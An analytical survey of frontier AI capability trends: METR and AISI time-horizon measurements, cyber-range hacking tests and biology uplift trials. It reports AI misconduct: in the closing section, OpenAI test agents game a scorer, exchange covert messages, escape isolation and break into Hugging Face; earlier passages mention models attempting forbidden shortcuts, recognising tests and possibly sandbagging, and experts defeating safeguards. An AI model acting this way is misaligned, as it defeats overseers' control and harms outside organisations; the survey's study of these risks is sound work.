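METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled contractors to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Leaving out some statistical detail, the curve is

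P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and 20% of the time on eight-hour tasks. METR then plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

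A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of all two-hour jobs. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors also don't know the project when they start a task, so they need longer than an experienced employee would.

The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% for that model, but only 27 minutes at 80%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard because he considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and a graph of 50% success doesn't address it. METR expects horizons at higher success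 rates to grow at a similar pace, but it hasn't measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all very short. Putting Opus 4.5's two horizons into the formula above gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That is too far outside the data to take literally, but Marcus is clearly right that a model can have a long horizon and still be unreliable. Unreliability matters less to an attacker who can fail many times without getting caught than to a hospital that wants to automate its prescriptions.

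### Doubling times for software and hacking

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and found the same long-run trend but faster recent growth.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the method to hacking. Its tasks ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, for instance by working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete at this success rate was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's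 GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, studied AI's offensive cyber capabilities using 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus also found faster growth in recent years.

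| Series | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software | 50% | Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| METR, software | 50% | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR, software | 50% | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| METR's data, analysed by AISI | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| AISI, hacking, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Earlier models | 8 months |
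| AISI, hacking, estimate of February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, hacking | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, hacking | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

Small differences in doubling time soon become large differences in capability. If the best model has a 16-minute horizon and the doubling time is 8 months, the horizon doubles three times in two years and reaches about 2.1 hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it doubles slightly more than five times and reaches about 9.2 hours. After four years, the horizons would be about 17 hours and 316 hours (about eight working weeks).

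Three groups found rapid growth using different tasks, which makes the finding more credible. But they tested many of the same models with much the same method, so their results could share its faults. AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model and doesn't offer it as a forecast.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reported on models' ability to help with AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

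### How far to trust the numbers

Each series is weakest at the top end, where the newest models are. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human times for them, and its longest task took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so researchers know that its horizon is long but can't tell how long. METR had 31 tasks of at least eight hours in January 2026, but had timed people on only five of them.

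This leaves very wide margins of error. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimates have also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake shortened recent horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

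By contrast, limiting how much a model can read and write understates what it can do. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This limit makes models comparable over time, but it understates recent models most, because they gain most from a larger allowance. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

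Each trend also depends on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even within that range, a 16-minute horizon would grow in two years to about 15 hours if it doubled every 4.1 months, but only about 7 hours if it doubled every 5.0 months.

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed for its human baseline are a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. Such flaws could badly distort the horizons without changing the doubling time much. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be double its correct length, and the line on the graph would be higher but no steeper.

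A November 2026 re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this distinction. It accounts for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, because the error would then change with task length. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

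The choice of tasks has had a larger effect on the trend. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mainly because GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by as much as 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The evidence that horizons double within a year is strong, but existing data aren't good enough to support a claim that depends on the difference between four months and five.

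### Exponential, S-shaped or faster still

Growth that will later level off or speed up can look exponential at first. For example, all three kinds of growth could start at 16 minutes with a doubling time of about 4.7 months.

| Kind of growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, levelling off at 40 hours | 91 minutes | 7.5 hours | 36 hours |
| Exponential | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours | 316 hours |
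| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 111 minutes | 29 hours | Infinite before this date |

After a year, nobody could distinguish these in real data. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, which is far wider than the gap between 91 and 111 minutes. The first two would still be hard to tell apart after two years, but by the fourth year one is nearly nine times the other.

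METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing and small changes in early data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but the growth could still be S-shaped, since the early part of such a curve shows no clear slowing either.

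The comparison also stops before much of the fastest growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but METR's estimate is 196 days when the analysis starts in 2019, 131 days when it starts in 2023 and 89 days when it starts in 2024. Growth may be speeding up continually, or it may have switched once to a steeper exponential when companies introduced reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) in late 2024. Only continual acceleration would imply that doubling times will keep getting shorter.

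Some of the apparent speed-up may also come from measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that human time is an uneven guide to how hard a task is for AI. Tasks that take people anywhere from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. He therefore argues that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easier stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, which could have made progress look faster than it was. But this can't explain why horizons kept doubling in under four months on the harder stretch, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to over five hours for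 Opus 4.5 that November, on METR's revised figures.

Intelligence has no agreed unit, as Lewis (2026) also stresses in *General capability*, so a doubled horizon isn't the same as doubled capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's seven-month trend and describes the AI of 2030 as roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. But the trend would give a horizon 5,000 times longer, and nobody knows how much more capable that would make a model.

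### Computing power and the companies' own indexes

As capability has grown, companies have rapidly increased the computing and money they put in. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. Investment also grew faster than the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years under Moore's law. Computing for training grew so much faster than chips improved that companies must have used many more chips or run them for longer. Spending can't outgrow the economy for ever, so if capability depends on it, horizons will eventually grow more slowly unless something else sustains their growth.

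AI's help with AI research might accelerate the growth of AI capability. From August to October 2026, METR examined unpublished data at Anthropic. Its main finding, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

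Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also cautions that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, but that this is hard to maintain once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

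The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI, so it doesn't directly contradict METR, but it gives reason for caution about the 80%.

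The other leading companies report less acceleration. OpenAI uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index had risen steadily, without speeding up significantly, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. But in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

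Steady progress on such an index can still mean exponential growth in task length. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months. If DeepMind's index works similarly, its report is evidence against an intelligence explosion under way in 2026, but not against the exponential trend.

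### How soon open-weight models follow

The trends above describe the best models at each date, which are usually available only through their developers. AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same hacking tests to find out how soon anyone can download a similarly capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months using its own tasks.

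At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model 4 to 7 months behind has a horizon roughly a half to a third as long. That leaves defenders little time to fix the weaknesses they have learned to look for from the newest closed models. Price is not much of an obstacle to attackers. AISI estimated that a simulated attack costing about $85 with the closed models cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But AISI doesn't claim that open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

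### Real work, adoption and harm

Naam mainly objects that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam calculates from the companies' published data that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time at real tasks that take people only about 16 minutes, and Google's at tasks that take about nine. Projections from test scores give task lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Part of the gap exists because experts who know a project work faster than METR's contractors, but Naam argues that this difference accounts for at most a factor of ten.

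A constant 33-fold gap would delay the trend by about five doublings, or two years at AISI's rate, but wouldn't change the rate of growth. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Treating these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fitting a curve like METR's gives a 50% horizon that grew from just under an hour to more than two hours, doubling in about five months. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 17. This calculation is crude, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Still, it suggests that Naam and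 the forecasters could both be partly right, because agents can complete much longer tasks some of the time but have not become much more reliable on short ones.

AI seems to lag further behind on work that a computer can't mark automatically. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Newsroom America adds that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had still gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried leading models on its own everyday work and that none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

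AI use can grow at a different rate from AI capability. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If that growth continued, use would double about every six weeks, while the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow organisations applies much better to other workplaces, few of which adopt AI as eagerly as an AI company.

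Harm may not follow either curve. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. Doubling a model's time horizon from one hour to two might make little difference to such an attack, but a later doubling could let a model finish it alone. The danger could therefore stay low for years and then rise suddenly. It could also rise much less than the test scores, because AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond.

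## Controlled tests of what AI can do in hacking and biology

AISI's tests on simulated networks are capability tests, in which researchers give a model a dangerous task in a sealed environment and see how far it gets. The other common design is the uplift study, which aims to measure how much more harm an attacker can do with AI than without it. Researchers give some volunteers access to AI and others only the ordinary internet, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Because nobody can run this experiment with real attackers, the volunteers do harmless tasks that need skills similar to those used in an attack.

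A capability test in hacking closely resembles a real attack, because a model can break into a computer on its own. Capability tests are much less realistic in biology, where a person has to handle the cells, so researchers there also need uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study of Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no biology lab experience, notes that such studies can take months to plan and run. By then, companies have usually released better models.

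### From "The Last Ones" to "Cooling Tower"

In spring 2026 AISI was using two simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, to test AI models. In each, the model started with a foothold inside the network and had to exploit a long chain of weaknesses without human help.

"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). Attacks on such systems can do physical damage, so a model that can complete one is more worrying than a model that can only steal files.

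Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that over 18 months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated company attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. None had finished it, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). By the end of April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both completed a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". A later version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete another, "Cooling Tower".

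| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

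Ten attempts are too few to rank models that get similar scores. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the results for "The Last Ones" don't establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. The change from never finishing to sometimes finishing is more informative.

Both ranges were easy targets, though. AISI acknowledges that they had no defenders or defensive software, and that a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In "The Last Ones", the designers had also built in a route for the attacker to follow.

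### "Zero Energy"

AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months on one of them, "Zero Energy", with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for general business, administration and research. It has strong access controls and automated protection on its machines, and nobody planted a route through it. The model's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

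AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cybersecurity simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra did it on the first try. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated technical fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs, and it succeeded in all the others, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

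However, a mistake in the setup made the task easier by letting the models reach internal systems directly. They should first have had to break into the machines facing the outside world, though they still had no passwords. The result is therefore strong evidence of what these models can do once they are inside a network, but very little evidence of whether they could get in. AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network.

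Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that the test also had nobody watching the network and no people or AI responding to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The range had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against helping with attacks.

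The missing defenders probably matter most, because a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra would have given a security team 15 hours to notice something odd and disconnect the affected machines. But other omissions made the range harder to attack than a real company, which would have staff to deceive and forgotten old computers. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said many live networks may be less secure than "Zero Energy", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

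Haigh also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a competent security team. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it is a much weaker claim than that AI could take over the internet, and no cyber range has tested whether an attack could spread from one organisation to thousands of others.

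### OpenAI's "critical" rating

OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

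In a test on real software, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find a way to break in. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also broke through the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

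Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The score is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

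The outside evidence is more mixed. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are evidently a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

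The published case for the first condition is thin. It covers only one browser and one operating system, which are not "many" systems, and OpenAI withheld both names to protect their users, so outsiders can't easily judge how well protected the two systems were. "Zero Energy" later gave some independent support for the second condition, because Astra, given only a goal, devised a complete attack on a fairly well-protected network.

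Woodward and Rogoyski think announcements about dangerous models partly serve developers' need to attract investment. But this rating also had a downside for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. And AISI, a government body with no AI products to sell, found a similar jump in ability.

### Kimi K3 and the value of safeguards

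Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how far such abilities had spread by July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it shortly before its planned open-weight release. In the joint assessment, which CAISI (2026) published on 23 July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

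The gap was wider in tests of writing attacks on individual flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, but it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious result. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. These results were preliminary and came from a small number of tests, but they all put Kimi K3 well behind the leaders.

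Even so, Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, only about three months after the first closed model did. An attacker who can easily try again may not mind failing nine times, although each failure on a real network risks alerting the owner. The model's safeguards didn't block any of its attempted attacks.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. The public versions are harder to misuse. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has other software to catch some of what gets through. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, says its experts found a general method of defeating the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers had made this harder,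 though. Defeating the safeguards against biological misuse took an expert ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If he is right, safeguards on closed models will have given defenders some extra time, but probably less than a year.

### Do the hacking tests exaggerate?

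Woodward and Rogoyski think that evaluations like these are better evidence of the direction of progress than of what attackers can achieve. They point out that AI-assisted attacks up to August 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords, and conclude that AI doesn't yet give attackers a way into systems with sound basic security. They also cite the NCSC, which observed in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

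"Zero Energy" weakens the argument about sound security, because the models found their own way through a network with strong controls. It doesn't address the argument about noise, since a range without defenders can't show whether a model would get caught. Irregular's results suggest that detection could still be a real obstacle. In its shorter tests, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evading defences.

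Scores can also overstate how well a model does the intended task if they include runs in which it cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of AISI's hacking tests tried shortcuts or forbidden actions. But a real attacker may look for the same unplanned shortcuts, so it would be a mistake to treat every such run as a failure.

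The testers think their results understate what the models can do. AISI called its findings on "Zero Energy" "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports, and thinks that a bigger budget, better tools or a human helper could each improve them. Earlier experiments support this. On "The Last Ones", AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit in its shorter tasks, and thought that models would probably still improve with more. When its staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a model, the success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup could match a reference score with about 13% of the tokens.

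A model might also hold back if it realises it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. AISI's 2025 report said that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but that researchers had not caught one doing so unprompted.

The critics and the testers could both be right, because they are talking about different things. The scores probably understate what a model with more money and better tools could do to an undefended network, and overstate what it would do to a company whose security team is actively defending it. These errors don't cancel out, and nobody knows how large either is. Testing with a larger token budget can't show how often defenders would win, so the most useful next step would be to test models on a range defended by a competent team. AISI said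 in May 2026 that it was working on adding active defences, but "Zero Energy" had only automated ones.

### Biology on a screen

Models have outscored experts on written questions about laboratory work for some time. According to METR, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions about what had gone wrong in experiments in their own specialities. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored about 56% on a set of virology questions, while 36 experts had averaged 22%.

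People without training also do much better at written tasks when they have AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biological security, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts who had only the internet, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting the best results the models could produce.

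AISI found something similar when it asked non-experts to write a plan for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The probability of success rose by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have.

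### Biology in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. The tasks represented the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters removed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

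The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

AI may still have helped a little. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

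Participants who had AI thought it less helpful by the end than they had in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which may be because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The models also made mistakes that a novice couldn't spot, often recommending the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

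The trial's null result is weak evidence because so few people in either group succeeded that an effect would have been hard to detect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a rise from 6.6% to about 12% statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect". That finding is still useful because the question tests had led many people to fear a large effect.

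AISI's laboratory studies are more worrying but harder to assess. AISI says that novices with AI succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Its 2025 report doesn't give the number of participants or the success rates for these studies, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed. Persistent people may also ask the AI more questions and be more likely to succeed even without its help. In the Active Site trial, heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells.

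The trial has two larger limitations. Its models date from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. It also studied beginners, so it didn't measure how much AI helps people with a biology degree, who can recognise a bad answer and already have the practical skills. Trained people who want to cause harm are much rarer than untrained ones, but they might gain more from AI.

OpenAI lacks this evidence, so as a precaution it treats GPT-6 Astra as "high" for biology, meaning the model might give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It made this decision because Astra passed three of four question tests, and it says laboratory studies could change the conclusion. Astra fell below the "critical" threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests of biological design, which are meant to show whether a model could help experts create something new and highly dangerous.

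### From a test result to a catastrophe

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs measure how often it succeeds when somebody has removed its safeguards, placed it inside the network and told it to attack, with nobody defending the network. The probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many people would try this, whether they could get a suitable model, whether they would avoid detection and how much damage would follow.

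To do 100 billion dollars of damage, an attacker could cause losses of 10 million dollars at each of 10,000 companies. At the median cost of a "Zero Energy" run, 10,000 attacks would cost only about 1.7 million dollars. But the first victims would raise the alarm, and the rest could install updates or disconnect their systems. A single attack on something that thousands of companies depend on would avoid that problem, but "Zero Energy" didn't test one.

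The 5.2% in the biology trial comes from participants who did the tasks separately, with a harmless virus, in a fully equipped laboratory, so it also isn't the chance that a novice with AI could start a pandemic. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials, choose a dangerous pathogen, complete the whole process and release the result without getting caught. But an attack with a pathogen that spreads from person to person might need to succeed only once, so even a very low success rate could be dangerous if enough people tried. Researchers use risk models to try to estimate these missing quantities.

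Failed tests are even harder to interpret than successful ones, which at least show that a model can do something under the stated conditions. A model may fail only because it needed more time, better tools or a few more months of development. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved "Zero Energy", and a company that relied on that result would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra.

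## AI systems acting outside their instructions

During several hacking tests in 2026, AI models broke into the computers of real organisations without being asked to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed these incidents between July and September. The incidents are the most direct evidence so far about loss of control, but they are hard to interpret because the people running the tests also made mistakes.

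### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a known software flaw and must produce a working attack that uses it. The agent proves its success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counted as a failure. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards meant to keep its models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability. It intended to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another.

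In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

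The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software service, then found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator control of one group of servers and copied four private collections of code.

The agents did much of this to fool a check that OpenAI had never set up. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the automated scorer would also check their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, to see how they got the flag. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report puts more weight on stealing solutions as a motive.

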